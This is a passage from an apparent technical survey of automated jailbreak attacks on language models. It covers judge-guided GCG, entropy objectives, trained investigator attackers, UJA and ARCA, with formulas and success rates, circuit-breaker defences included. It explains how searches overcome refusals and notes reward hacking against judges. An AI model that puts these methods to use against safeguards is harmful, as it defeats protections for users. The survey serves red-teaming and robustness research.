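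$$\ell(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log P(y_i \mid x)$$

A response has a positive weight if it scores above the average of the others and a negative weight if it scores below it. The search makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. GCG's loss is only used to make a single, fixed response more likely.

The affirmative objective is a special case of this loss. Suppose the program uses the affirmative prefix as its only response instead of sampling from the model, gives that prefix a score of 1 and subtracts no baseline. The loss is then $-\log P(y^* \mid x)$, as in GCG. Seen this way, GCG estimates the average harm of the model's responses from one response that the model may never give.

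### One update with three responses

Suppose the program has sampled three responses to the current prompt, with these made-up scores:

| Response | Judge's score | Average of the other two | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Here" and answers the request | 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| Opens with "Sure, here is" and turns into a joke | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Refuses | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 |

The program now compares two token swaps. The first changes the log-probabilities of the three responses by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2, so the loss falls by

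$$0.75 \times 0.5 - 0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.2 = 0.435$$

The second swap changes them by +0.6, +0.8 and +0.4. It does more for the harmful answer than the first swap does, but it also makes the joke and the refusal more likely, and the loss falls by only

$$0.75 \times 0.6 - 0.30 \times 0.8 - 0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.03$$

The program picks the first swap. A search targeting the affirmative prefix would probably have picked the second, because that swap most increases the probability of the response that begins with that prefix.

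If all three responses scored zero, all the weights would be zero too, and the loss would give the search no direction. This is a common situation early in an attack on a model that refuses nearly everything. Geisler and colleagues deal with it by changing the weights slightly:

$$w_i = J(y_i) - \frac{1}{K}\Big(0.1 + \sum_{j \neq i} J(y_j)\Big)$$

This amounts to comparing each response's score with the average of the other scores and an imaginary score of 0.1. If all three responses score 0, each now has a weight of about −0.03, and the search moves away from them. If all three score 1, each has a weight of 0.30, and the search moves towards them.

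### Consistency in theory and in the program

Geisler and colleagues take the idea of a consistent objective from a 2020 study of attacks on defended classifiers by Tramèr and colleagues. An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The average score $V(x)$ is consistent if the judge is well calibrated. An estimate of it from samples is consistent only in the limit of many samples, which is why Geisler and colleagues call their objective "(asymptotically) consistent".

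Their program uses at most four responses at each step, and only one of them is a random sample:

- The seed is a string that the researchers supply, normally the same affirmative prefix that GCG uses. If it is short, the attacked model continues it to 128 tokens.
- The greedy response is the one the model gives under greedy decoding.
- The random response comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.7.
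- The harmful response is the most likely harmful one that the search has come across so far, if there is one.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is "not strictly consistent". One reason is that each weight depends on the other responses. With plain leave-one-out weights, three responses that all scored 0.9 would give a loss of zero even though the suffix was working very well, and a worse suffix from an earlier step could easily have a lower loss. The loss can still rank the swaps within one step, where the responses and weights stay fixed, but it is a poor way to compare steps. To choose the final suffix, the program uses a modified loss that adds a penalty of 10 whenever the greedy response is harmless.

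The new objective also takes much more computation. On Llama 3 8B, a step of the original GCG took about 1.3 seconds, while a step with the judge took from 2.6 seconds for short, harmless responses to 13.2 seconds for long, harmful ones. Calculating the probabilities of long responses under 512 different prompts took most of that time. In a separate comparison on 50 requests, Geisler and colleagues let the original GCG run for 5,000 steps instead of 500. The attacks with the judge still had higher success rates for most running times, so extra computation does not account for the improvement.

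### Success rates with each objective

The main experiment ran one trial on each of 200 HarmBench requests and counted a success if HarmBench's judge classified the greedy response as harmful. Geisler and colleagues also changed the objective in a second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD treats each position in the prompt as a blend of tokens, adjusts all the positions at once, and then converts the blends back into real tokens.

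| Attacked model | GCG, affirmative prefix | GCG, judge | PGD, affirmative prefix | PGD, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

Attacks succeeded more often with the judge's ratings than with the phrase in all ten comparisons, though with PGD on Llama 2 the gain was only five percentage points. Some successful attacks produced responses that a search for an affirmative prefix would never have rewarded, including a few in which the model began by refusing and then answered the request.

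For GCG, the same judge guided the search and decided which attacks had succeeded, which could favour the new objective. PGD provides a partial check, because a smaller judge based on Mistral 7B guided its search and HarmBench's usual judge, based on Llama 2 13B, made the final decision. On the first 128 tokens of Gemma 1.1 7B's responses, the Mistral judge counted 93% of the attacks with the new objective as successes, and the Llama judge counted 77%. For attacks with the affirmative objective, which no judge had guided, the rates were 52% and 54%. So the search had found some responses that suited the Mistral judge in particular. On Llama 3, the Llama judge counted fewer successes for the new objective than for the affirmative one at 128 tokens (48% against 55%), but the order reversed at 512 tokens.

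*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GCG comparison with StrongREJECT, a judge that was not part of the attack. Both versions ran for 250 steps on 100 HarmBench requests, and success was measured with one response per request and with the best of fifty. One of the models was a version of Llama 2 with "deep alignment", meaning it had been trained to return to a refusal even after a partly affirmative opening.

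| Attacked model | One response: affirmative prefix | One response: judge | Best of 50: affirmative prefix | Best of 50: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 37% | 65% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6% | 12% | 37% | 54% |

The judge's ratings still did better than the affirmative prefix, but by less than in Geisler and colleagues' original experiment. Even these smaller gaps are uncertain, because in another of their experiments, also with 250 steps, Beyer and colleagues recorded a best-of-fifty rate of 79% for the affirmative prefix on Llama 3.1 8B, which is higher than either figure in the table.

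### Attacking a model with circuit breakers

The difference between the objectives matters most for a defence that does not depend on how a response begins. The main method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), representation rerouting, is such a defence. It trains the model to shift its internal activations during a harmful answer away from those that would normally produce it. To check the effect, the researchers started Llama-3-8B-Instruct's response with the beginning of a harmful answer and compared the activations with and without the defence. They also tried an alternative, harmfulness probing, which only monitors the activations and stops the response if it detects harm.

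Getting a model defended by rerouting to say "Sure, here is" gains an attacker very little, because the defence is meant to act on whatever harmful content comes next. Geisler and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers, using several strings. The attack tries to make the string likely under the string objective, but uses it only as the seed when the objective is the judge's ratings.

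| Objective | String | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the string | Affirmative prefix | 35% | 2% |
| Probability of the string | AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| Judge's ratings | Affirmative prefix | 73% | 23% |
| Judge's ratings | AdvPrefix | 81% | 48% |
| Judge's ratings | Earlier harmful answer | not tested | 50%, on a subset |

On the undefended model, a better string helped about as much as a better objective. GCG reached 70% with an AdvPrefix string and 73% with the judge and the old prefix. With circuit breakers, the new objective helped more than the new string, and using both worked far better than either alone. Geisler and colleagues had chosen the AdvPrefix strings for the undefended Llama 3, so strings chosen for the defended model might have narrowed the gap.

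The 50% in the last row is not directly comparable with the other figures. For that test, Geisler and colleagues used harmful answers from earlier attacks on the undefended model as seeds, so they could include only requests for which such an attack had worked. These requests are presumably easier, and the seeds gave the search complete examples of harmful answers from a closely related model. If the subset was the 73% of requests on which the judge's ratings had succeeded before, a 50% success rate on it would equal about 37% of the full set, plus any successes among the omitted requests. In their abstract, Geisler and colleagues report an improvement from 2% to 50%, which compares a rate for all the requests with a rate for the subset. The rate rose from 2% to 23% when both versions used the affirmative prefix, and from 14% to 48% when both used AdvPrefix strings.

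Beyer and colleagues found almost no improvement on the model with circuit breakers. The success rates for the affirmative prefix and the judge's ratings were 3% and 4% with one response per request, and 12% and 13% with the best of fifty. They ran half as many steps as Geisler and colleagues, on fewer requests, and either difference could have affected the result, as could the judge. Geisler and colleagues noticed that the defended model often began to stutter late in its responses, and StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, may score such responses lower.

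A short report by Schwinn and Geisler, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), had already given reason to doubt the defence. Their attack changed the numerical representations of the input tokens directly, without having to find real tokens to match, and succeeded every time. An attacker who can do this has more freedom than one who can only write a prompt, so the success rate does not measure how often a prompt would work.

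### How far the method still leans on a string

On the defended model, changing only the seed raised the success rate from 23% to 48%. A method that truly ignored wording would not be so sensitive to a string that the researchers supply. Geisler and colleagues tested the parts of their sampling strategy by adding them one at a time, with Llama 3 8B as the attacked model:

| Responses in the loss | Success rate |
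|---|---|
| Seed only, as in the original GCG | 35% |
| Seed and random response | 36% |
| The same, with the seed continued to 128 tokens | 34% |
| The same, plus the harmful response found so far | 56% |
| The same, plus the greedy response (the full method) | 73% |

The researchers ran these tests on 50 requests, so small differences between the rows mean little, although the first and last figures match those for all 200. The large differences come from the last two additions. The random response, the part that corresponds most closely to the derivation, made no difference when added to the seed alone. The search improved once it could keep a harmful response it had already found. Adding the greedy response also helped, perhaps partly because the final test used it.

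Every row includes the seed, and the program keeps the seed's score at 0.5 or higher, whatever score the judge gives it. At the start of an attack, when the greedy and random responses are both refusals with a score of 0, the seed therefore has a weight of about +0.47 and each refusal has a weight of −0.20. The search then moves toward "Sure, here is", much as GCG does, and away from the model's current refusals.

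The seed matters less once the model produces something harmful. If the other three responses all score 1 and the seed stays at 0.5, the seed's weight becomes about −0.28, and the search starts to move away from it. Geisler and colleagues show this in one attack on Llama 3, where the random response was harmful at step 7 and the greedy response at step 17. The seed became more likely up to that point and less likely afterwards, but it was never very likely.

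This may help explain a result that puzzled Beyer and colleagues. When they followed attacks step by step, they found that GCG mainly made refusals rarer. On most models, the share of harmful answers among non-refusals hardly changed. They had expected this from the affirmative prefix, which does not reward harm, but the version with the judge showed nearly the same pattern, even when they used StrongREJECT as the judge inside the attack. An objective that initially favours an affirmative opening over a refusal would be expected to suppress refusals first. Testing whether this is the cause would require running the attack without the seed, which neither group did.

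Geisler and colleagues also tested separately the two uses of the loss, proposing swaps through its gradient and choosing among them. Choosing among random swaps with the judge-based loss still worked much better than the original GCG. Using that loss to choose among swaps proposed from the gradient of the affirmative prefix also worked well. Much of the benefit therefore comes from ranking the candidates better, and the REINFORCE gradient matters less than the derivation might suggest. Geisler and colleagues think this is because GCG tries so many different swaps at each step that good ones are usually among them.

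Other attacks also avoid using a phrase chosen in advance. Xiu and colleagues choose one of the model's own responses as the next target string, whereas REINFORCE gives several responses positive or negative weights at once. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their work on untargeted attacks, uses the judge's gradients. The program alters the numerical representation of the model's current response until the judge classifies it as unsafe, penalising changes that take it too far from the original meaning. It then looks for a suffix that moves the attacked model's output in the same direction, and repeats. Each round still aims at a particular response, but nobody writes that response beforehand. Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 96.8% on AdvBench with 100 steps.

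### Rewarding variety instead of harm

Beyer and colleagues also tested an objective with no target string, no seed and no judge during the search. It looks only at the model's probabilities for the first token of the response and rewards prompts that spread them out. The measure of spread is entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid x) \log P(v \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is a set of allowed tokens, which excludes control tokens such as the one that ends a response, and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 over that set. If a model begins with "I" 97% of the time and with each of three other words 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.17, compared with about 1.39 if it uses all four equally often. A model with safety training usually has a few standard ways to begin a refusal, so a prompt that spreads out the first-token probabilities makes other beginnings more likely, and some of those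 may lead to a harmful answer.

The attacker then has to draw many responses and pick out the harmful ones. This costs little compared with the search. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one step of GCG takes as much computation as generating about 92 responses of 256 tokens. Using GCG's search with both objectives, they obtained these success rates:

| Attacked model | 5 steps, best of 50: prefix | 5 steps, best of 50: entropy | 250 steps, one response: prefix | 250 steps, one response: entropy | 250 steps, best of 50: prefix | 250 steps, best of 50: entropy |
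|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 56% | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 64% | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With a single response, entropy was the worse objective on every model after 250 steps, as expected from an attack that makes the response less predictable. With fifty responses, the two objectives performed similarly, except on the model with circuit breakers, where entropy did worse. More varied openings may help little against a defence that acts on the content of the answer. Entropy had its clearest advantage on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 after five steps.

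Raising the temperature makes every token less predictable, and at high settings the responses stop making sense, whereas the entropy objective disturbs only the first token and lets the model continue normally. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling fifty responses to the plain requests gave a success rate of 46%, and sampling a thousand gave 65%, while the entropy attack reached 84% with fifty. When Beyer and colleagues extended the objective to more tokens, the results did not improve and some responses became incoherent.

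Beyer and colleagues found that the first words of the entropy attack's harmful answers were closer to those the same models use when answering harmless requests. An affirmative prefix can also mislead a search. For a request about a romance scam, HarmBench's target string mistakenly refers to a technical-support scam. The attack with that string made Llama 3.1 8B write about technical support, while the entropy attack made it write about the romance scam.

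More natural answers were not more harmful, however. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy attack produced relatively more responses with StrongREJECT scores between 0.2 and 0.4, which are mostly compliant but incomplete or irrelevant. The affirmative prefix produced relatively more high-scoring responses. The entropy objective doesn't reward harm, so it can move a model away from its usual refusal without steering it towards a useful answer.

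Beyer and colleagues were surprised that the entropy attack worked on the deeply aligned Llama 2. They suggest that the model's training covered only one kind of affirmative opening, not the wider range that their objective brings out. Their figures only weakly support this explanation, because the ordinary affirmative prefix succeeded on the same model 52% of the time, compared with 55% for the entropy attack.

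## One attacker asked for an exact string and for a described behaviour

GCG and the attacks built on it run a new search for each request or batch of requests. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models, which they call investigators, to write the prompts. An investigator receives a description of the outcome the attacker wants and writes a prompt in ordinary language to produce it. Most of the computation goes into training, so attacking a new goal takes only a few samples.

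Li and colleagues set two kinds of goal. In string elicitation, the attacked model has to produce an exact text, while in rubric elicitation it can produce any text that satisfies a rubric. They trained attackers in much the same way for both, which makes it easier to see how the goal affects what an attacker learns.

### How an investigator learns

Write $q(x \mid y)$ for the probability that an investigator, given the string $y$, proposes the prompt $x$. Li and colleagues wanted prompts that work, differ from one another and read like natural text. Their objective has a term for each:

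$$\mathbb{E}[\log P(y \mid x)] + \beta_1 H(q) - \beta_2 H(q, P)$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the string likely. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how widely the investigator spreads its probability over different prompts. The last term subtracts the average of $-\log P(x)$, which favours fluent prompts. This average is large for gibberish because the attacked model gives gibberish a low probability.

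The training has three stages:

1. Supervised training on reversed pairs. Getting a response from a prompt is easy, but finding a prompt for a given response is hard. Li and colleagues therefore took prompts from an existing dataset, recorded the attacked model's responses, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator proposes several prompts for a string, and the program compares them in pairs by $\log P(y \mid x)$. It then trains the investigator to make the better prompt of each pair more likely, without letting it move too far from its starting point.
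3. Frank-Wolfe rounds. The program repeats DPO from the supervised investigator, but lowers the reward for prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would have proposed. The final attacker combines the investigators from all the rounds.

The third stage is needed because DPO has a single weight, which forces $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to be equal, and in practice some investigators settled on one kind of prompt. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956, allows the two weights to differ. In round $i$, the reward is

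$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar{q}_{i-1}(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2$$

where $\bar{q}_{i-1}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. As a made-up example, let $\lambda$ be 0.5. A familiar prompt with $\log P(y \mid x) = -1$ and $\log \bar{q} = -10$ earns $-1 + 5 = 4$. An unfamiliar prompt with values of $-15$ and $-60$ earns $-15 + 30 = 15$, so the investigator learns to prefer it, even though it is much worse at producing the string. A random jumble of words could earn more still. What holds the investigator back from that is mainly DPO's pull towards the supervised starting point.

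### The repetition strategy

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a version of Llama-3.1 8B without instruction training. They had the model continue 64-token passages of web text, then used the investigators to look for prompts that would produce each of 4,096 continuations. Log-probabilities closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average log-probability of the string | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
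|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the strings more likely but cut the entropy by more than half, because the investigator had learned to put the string into the prompt. A model is likely to repeat text it has just been given. For a passage about red pandas, the supervised investigator wrote a general introduction to the animal, while the DPO investigator restated nearly the whole passage. Later rounds penalised this approach, and the investigator found others. In round 2, its prompt listed facts about the animal, and in round 3, its prompt was the opening of a news report that could lead into the passage.

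The combined entropy of 1.432 equals the average of the four rounds' entropies, so it seems to measure how varied the prompts are within a typical round but not how much they differ between rounds. The "best of several" column is better evidence that the variety is useful, because the combined attacker's average prompt is worse than the DPO investigator's but its best prompt is better. Different strategies evidently suit different strings.

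Li and colleagues then attacked the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1 8B. Their goals were the same 574 harmful strings from AdvBench that Hayase and colleagues used, plus 50 of AdvBench's harmful requests. For each goal, the investigator wrote 25 prompts and submitted the one with the best score.

| Investigator | Harmful strings: success | Entropy | Harmful requests: success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
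| Supervised training only | 2.6% | 0.354 | 42% | 0.333 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 98.8% | 0.107 | 98% | 0.299 |
| Round 2 | 95.3% | 0.483 | 88% | 0.287 |
| Round 3 | 97.6% | 0.644 | 80% | 0.394 |
| Round 4 | 98.1% | 1.697 | 86% | 0.551 |
| All four rounds combined | 97.7% | 3.416 | 98% | 2.079 |

On the harmful strings, the later rounds raised the entropy without clearly changing the strategy. Li and colleagues give one example prompt from each of the four rounds, all for the same threat. Each prompt contains the threat and tells the model to repeat it, and the later ones reword the instruction and add garbled phrases. One example per round is limited evidence, but the penalty applies to a prompt's wording, so rewording the request can avoid it as well as a new strategy can.

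Repetition is also easy to learn. A much smaller investigator, with one billion parameters, succeeded on all the harmful strings but only 84% of the harmful requests. The 98.8% result therefore has the same weakness as the repetition that Hayase and colleagues used to start their search.

Reinforcement learning can narrow an attacker's strategies even when the target isn't an exact string. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained attackers on three tasks, with rewards based on string matching, a model's judgment, or both. Each attacker tended to converge on one pattern. On the AdvBench strings, the attacker learned to request an article supporting the harmful behaviour. To make a model retract a correct answer, the attacker learned to insist that the answer was wrong. When the researchers trained several attackers on one example each,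 the attackers converged on different patterns, some of which worked poorly on the rest of the test set.

### Harmful requests through an affirmative prefix

Li and colleagues also turned the harmful requests into a string elicitation task, even though many different answers would count as success. The investigator's target string was an affirmative prefix that restated the request, and the attacked model had to continue after it. To discourage reward hacking, they added a judge, Llama-3.1 8B, to the DPO reward. It rated each response's harmfulness from 1 to 10.

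The judge's instructions were aimed at the fault that Zhu and colleagues had found in GCG's objective. They included two sample responses that deserved a score of 2. One answered a request about explosives with a cake recipe, and the other began with the right prefix but then discussed an unrelated company scandal. The investigator could therefore gain little by getting the prefix alone.

Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the DPO investigator in their main comparison, but 98% in the breakdown by round. They used a GPT-4 grader and acknowledge that it sometimes counts failures as successes. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that widely used GPT-4-based judging overstated attack success by an average of 27%. The example prompts also give some reason for caution. One from round 3 asks for a single line, and one from round 4 asks for a single sentence that includes the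 affirmative prefix, so a model could comply with either without giving an attacker much help.

The example from the DPO round specifies exactly how the model should begin its response. The attacker learned this kind of instruction from the reward, whereas Yang and colleagues had added it to GCG by hand.

The data used in the supervised stage hardly affected results on Llama-3.1 8B but did affect results on other models. WildChat, the usual choice, contains real conversations, and some of its users may have been attempting jailbreaks. With WildChat, prompts developed on Llama-3.1 8B worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26% of requests. With UltraChat, which contains synthetic conversations, no prompts worked on Claude, although the success rate on Llama-3.1 8B was still 100%. Some of the strategies that transferred to Claude may therefore have come from WildChat's users rather than from the search.

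### Behaviours described by a rubric

A model can express a false statement or an odd personality in many ways, so a list of harmful strings is of little use for finding either. Li and colleagues used rubrics instead. For hallucinations, they took common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA question set and checked whether a response supported the wrong answer. For aberrant behaviours, they used GPT-4o to extract descriptions from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A response counted as a success if it suggested that the speaker behaved as described. There were 3,600 rubrics for hallucinations and 3,804 for aberrant behaviours.

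With 25 attempts per rubric, the combined attacker succeeded on 85.2% of the hallucinations and 80.7% of the aberrant behaviours. Pooling the attempts from all three Frank-Wolfe rounds raised the success rate on hallucinations to 93%.

Investigators with only supervised training had already reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so most of this success did not depend on reinforcement learning. On the harmful strings, they had reached only 2.6%. Supervised training teaches an investigator to write prompts on the right subject, which is often enough when any suitable wording counts but seldom elicits an exact sentence.

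Some of the successes are also less alarming than their labels imply. One rubric required support for the idea that a vampire's bite turns a person into a vampire. The investigator wrote a first-person horror scene, and the model joined in with the fiction. The verifier counted this as a hallucination, although the model was probably not making a factual claim. In another prompt, the investigator asked about the cues bullfighters use to provoke a bull, and the model included the colour of the cape. This is closer to a real error, because the prompt left the model free to correct the misconception.

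For aberrant behaviours, the examples from all three rounds gave the model a passage about someone who could not throw things away and asked for a rewrite, mostly in that person's voice. The result satisfies a rubric about such a person, but it shows that the model can follow a rewriting instruction, not that it has a troubling personality. These prompts resemble the repetition strategy, probably because of how Li and colleagues trained the investigators for rubrics.

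### Why a rubric became a string

The direct way to train a rubric investigator is to run each of its prompts on the attacked model and reward it when the response satisfies the rubric. Li and colleagues tried this first but got better results by splitting the task in two. One model receives the rubric and writes a response $y$ that would satisfy it, with a verifier's score as its reward. A second model looks for a prompt $x$ that makes the attacked model produce $y$. Its reward is $\log P(y \mid x)$, the same as in string elicitation.

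They compared the two approaches on rubrics about ordinary conversations. The score is the log-probability that the verifier gives to the desired answer.

| Investigator | Verifier's score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.13 | 32% |
| One-stage DPO | −1.13 | 32% |
| Two-stage DPO | −0.70 | 50% |
| The original prompts | −0.77 | 46% |

Direct training gave no improvement over supervised training. The two-stage investigator even did better than the prompts the rubrics came from. It may have found clearer ways to bring out the behaviour, or its first stage may have learned to write responses that suited the verifier. Li and colleagues saw some reward hacking against judges elsewhere in their experiments.

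A short derivation shows how the two-stage reward relates to the target-free objective. Let $J(y)$ be the probability that the verifier gives to the desired answer, and let $V(x)$ be its average over the attacked model's responses. For any distribution $g$ over responses,

$$\log V(x) = \log \sum_y g(y)\, \frac{P(y \mid x)\, J(y)}{g(y)} \;\geq\; \sum_y g(y)\big[\log J(y) + \log P(y \mid x) - \log g(y)\big]$$

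because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. If $g$ puts all its weight on one response $y^*$, this becomes

$$\log V(x) \geq \log J(y^*) + \log P(y^* \mid x)$$

The first stage raises $\log J(y^*)$ and the second raises $\log P(y^* \mid x)$. Li and colleagues do not derive their method from the bound, but it can work because, by the bound, a prompt that makes a suitable response likely must also have a high average score.

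However, the bound can be extremely loose. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the attacked model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole response is then about 0.00003, even if the model satisfies the rubric in other words 40% of the time. An investigator can effectively raise the probability of that particular response by putting much of the response's text into the prompt, as it did with the passages for rewriting. The second investigator was trained without the freedom of wording that the rubric allows in the final test.

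In return, every prompt gets an informative score, whereas with a direct reward most prompts may score zero. This advantage cannot fully explain the comparison in the table, where success was common even before DPO. It matters more for harmful requests that the attacked model nearly always refuses.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, compared three ways of training on such requests. All three used a strict rubric, and none required a single fixed response:

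- Direct training rewards the attacker for the original model's responses.
- The propensity bound (PRBO) takes responses from a modified model that refuses less often, and corrects their scores for how likely they would be from the original model. In the formula above, the modified model plays the part of $g$.
- A curriculum of models starts the attacker on a version of the model that seldom refuses and moves it step by step to the original.

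Each attacker was trained on eight behaviours and tested on 39 others. The table gives the share of single attempts that met every criterion in the rubric.

| Attacked model | Direct | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

Direct training can therefore work, but not reliably. Two of its three runs on Gemma 4 had almost no success. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that, on gpt-oss-120b, easier behaviours in the training set prepared the attacker for harder ones. When they trained a separate attacker for each of several especially difficult behaviours, direct training and PRBO each succeeded in only one of twelve combinations of behaviour and attacked model. The curriculum had the highest average in all twelve.

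The curriculum makes successes less rare without requiring any particular text. At every step, the reward depends only on whether the response satisfies the rubric. PRBO is closer to a string objective because it measures how likely the original model is to give responses that another model wrote, but it uses many responses and draws new ones for each prompt. Transluce, the nonprofit research lab behind PRBO, used it to search for behaviours of concern in open-weight models. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents the lab's work, its attackers found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

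### The Untargeted Jailbreak Attack

Huang and colleagues use a similar division in their Untargeted Jailbreak Attack (UJA), although UJA searches for a prompt directly and does not train an attacker. Their objective is the judge's score for the attacked model's response. Since no gradient runs back through the generated text, they split the problem into finding a harmful response and finding a prompt for it:

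$$r^* = \arg\max_r J(r), \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x \big\lVert z(x) - z(r^*) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $z(x)$ and $z(r^*)$ are numerical representations of the model's response to $x$ and of the chosen response. As in their later NonTextual Target Attack, the program uses the judge's gradient to change the model's current response, usually a refusal, into an unsafe one, then adjusts the prompt so that the model's response matches it.

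The judge and the attacked model may split text into different tokens. In the experiments, for example, "crazy" is one token for the judge but two for Llama-3. UJA therefore uses a table of matching tokens to translate the changes from one vocabulary to the other, then generates a new response and repeats the process.

Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in turn also solves the original one. The proof treats prompts and responses as continuous quantities and assumes that some prompt produces the chosen response exactly. With real tokens, the attacked model may hardly ever give the response the judge rates most harmful, and a slightly less harmful response might have been far easier to obtain.

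UJA and the other gradient-based attacks could each take up to 100 steps. The GPTFuzzer classifier guided UJA's search, and HarmBench's classifier provided a separate evaluation. The rates below are averages over six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. COLD-Attack uses gradients to search for a fluent prompt that elicits an affirmative prefix, and PAP uses a language model to rewrite requests more persuasively.

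| Attack | AdvBench: search judge | AdvBench: separate judge | HarmBench: search judge | HarmBench: separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.3% | 39.3% | 25.7% | 40.2% |
| AdvPrefix | 41.0% | 27.8% | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| COLD-Attack | 52.5% | 44.3% | 37.7% | 43.7% |
| PAP | 24.5% | 63.7% | 18.3% | 62.5% |
| UJA | 80.7% | 63.2% | 60.8% | 62.5% |

Under both judges, UJA did better than the attacks that target a prefix, though the limit of 100 steps puts GCG at a disadvantage, since it normally runs for 500. UJA did better than PAP under only one judge. Under the separate judge, PAP did just as well as UJA on both test sets without using gradients.

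Another test shows how much a judge's reported success rates depend on whether it guides the search. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPTFuzzer with Llama Guard 3 as the judge guiding attacks on Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, the AdvBench success rates measured by GPTFuzzer fell by 36 and 24 percentage points, while those measured by HarmBench's classifier fell by only 7 and 8. Many of the responses that GPTFuzzer had counted as harmful were evidently suited to GPTFuzzer in particular. GPTFuzzer also sees only the response, so it can accept harmful text that does not answer the request, whereas HarmBench's classifier sees both.

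Huang and colleagues also removed the first part of UJA and had the second part target a fixed affirmative prefix. Averaged over four models and both judges, the success rate fell from 69.6% to 55.0%. Because the prompt search stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that choosing the response during the search helps. The size of the gain is uncertain because the separate judge's figures for the full attack differ from those in the main results. On Qwen-3, the fixed prefix scored slightly higher than the full attack under the search judge, 61% against 59%.

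UJA is therefore less constrained than GCG, but each change to the prompt still aims at one response. UJA replaces that response at every step and can stop as soon as the model produces anything the judge considers unsafe. In Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, the second investigator receives no credit during training for a prompt that elicits a response satisfying the rubric in different words.

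The spread of UJA's responses is weaker evidence of its freedom. Huang and colleagues plotted harmful responses by meaning on a two-dimensional map, and UJA's covered a larger area than those of GCG, COLD-Attack or AdvPrefix. But each attack started from the same list of requests, so UJA found more varied answers to known requests and not necessarily new kinds of harm.

### Changing the prompt and the output together

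An earlier method avoids settling on a response before looking for the prompt. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced ARCA, which can treat the output as part of the search. It maximises

$$\phi(x, y) + c \log P(y \mid x)$$

where $\phi$ scores the prompt and output for the behaviour of interest and $c$ is a weight. ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. If $\phi$ is the logarithm of a judge's score and $c$ is 1, this is the one-response bound from the rubric task, except that the response can change along with the prompt. The search can then give up some harmfulness for an output that the model is much more likely to produce.

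The second term also helps ensure that the model produces the output. If the whole string has a probability above 0.5, every token in it does too, so greedy decoding will produce the string exactly.

Jones and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models without safety training. With the output fixed, they looked for prompts that produced toxic comments of one to three tokens. They barred the prompt and output from sharing tokens, which ruled out the repetition strategy, and the search failed on most three-token comments. Its prompts had at most eight tokens, so the result is not directly comparable with the 98.8% that Li and colleagues achieved on much longer strings. Still, it suggests that the task becomes much harder when the prompt cannot contain the target string.

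Without being given an exact output, ARCA looked for harmless-looking prompts that led to toxic text. It found hundreds for GPT-2, including openings about celebrities that the model completed with insults or false accusations. AutoPrompt, the older search method, found none because it had no good way to choose output tokens that followed from the ones before them.

Letting the search choose the output also made the scoring easier to exploit. When Jones and colleagues used neural toxicity classifiers in the objective, the search found non-toxic text that the classifiers scored as toxic. They replaced the classifiers with a much cruder measure that scores each token's toxicity without considering how the tokens combine. This measure was harder to exploit, but it could only detect toxicity in individual words.

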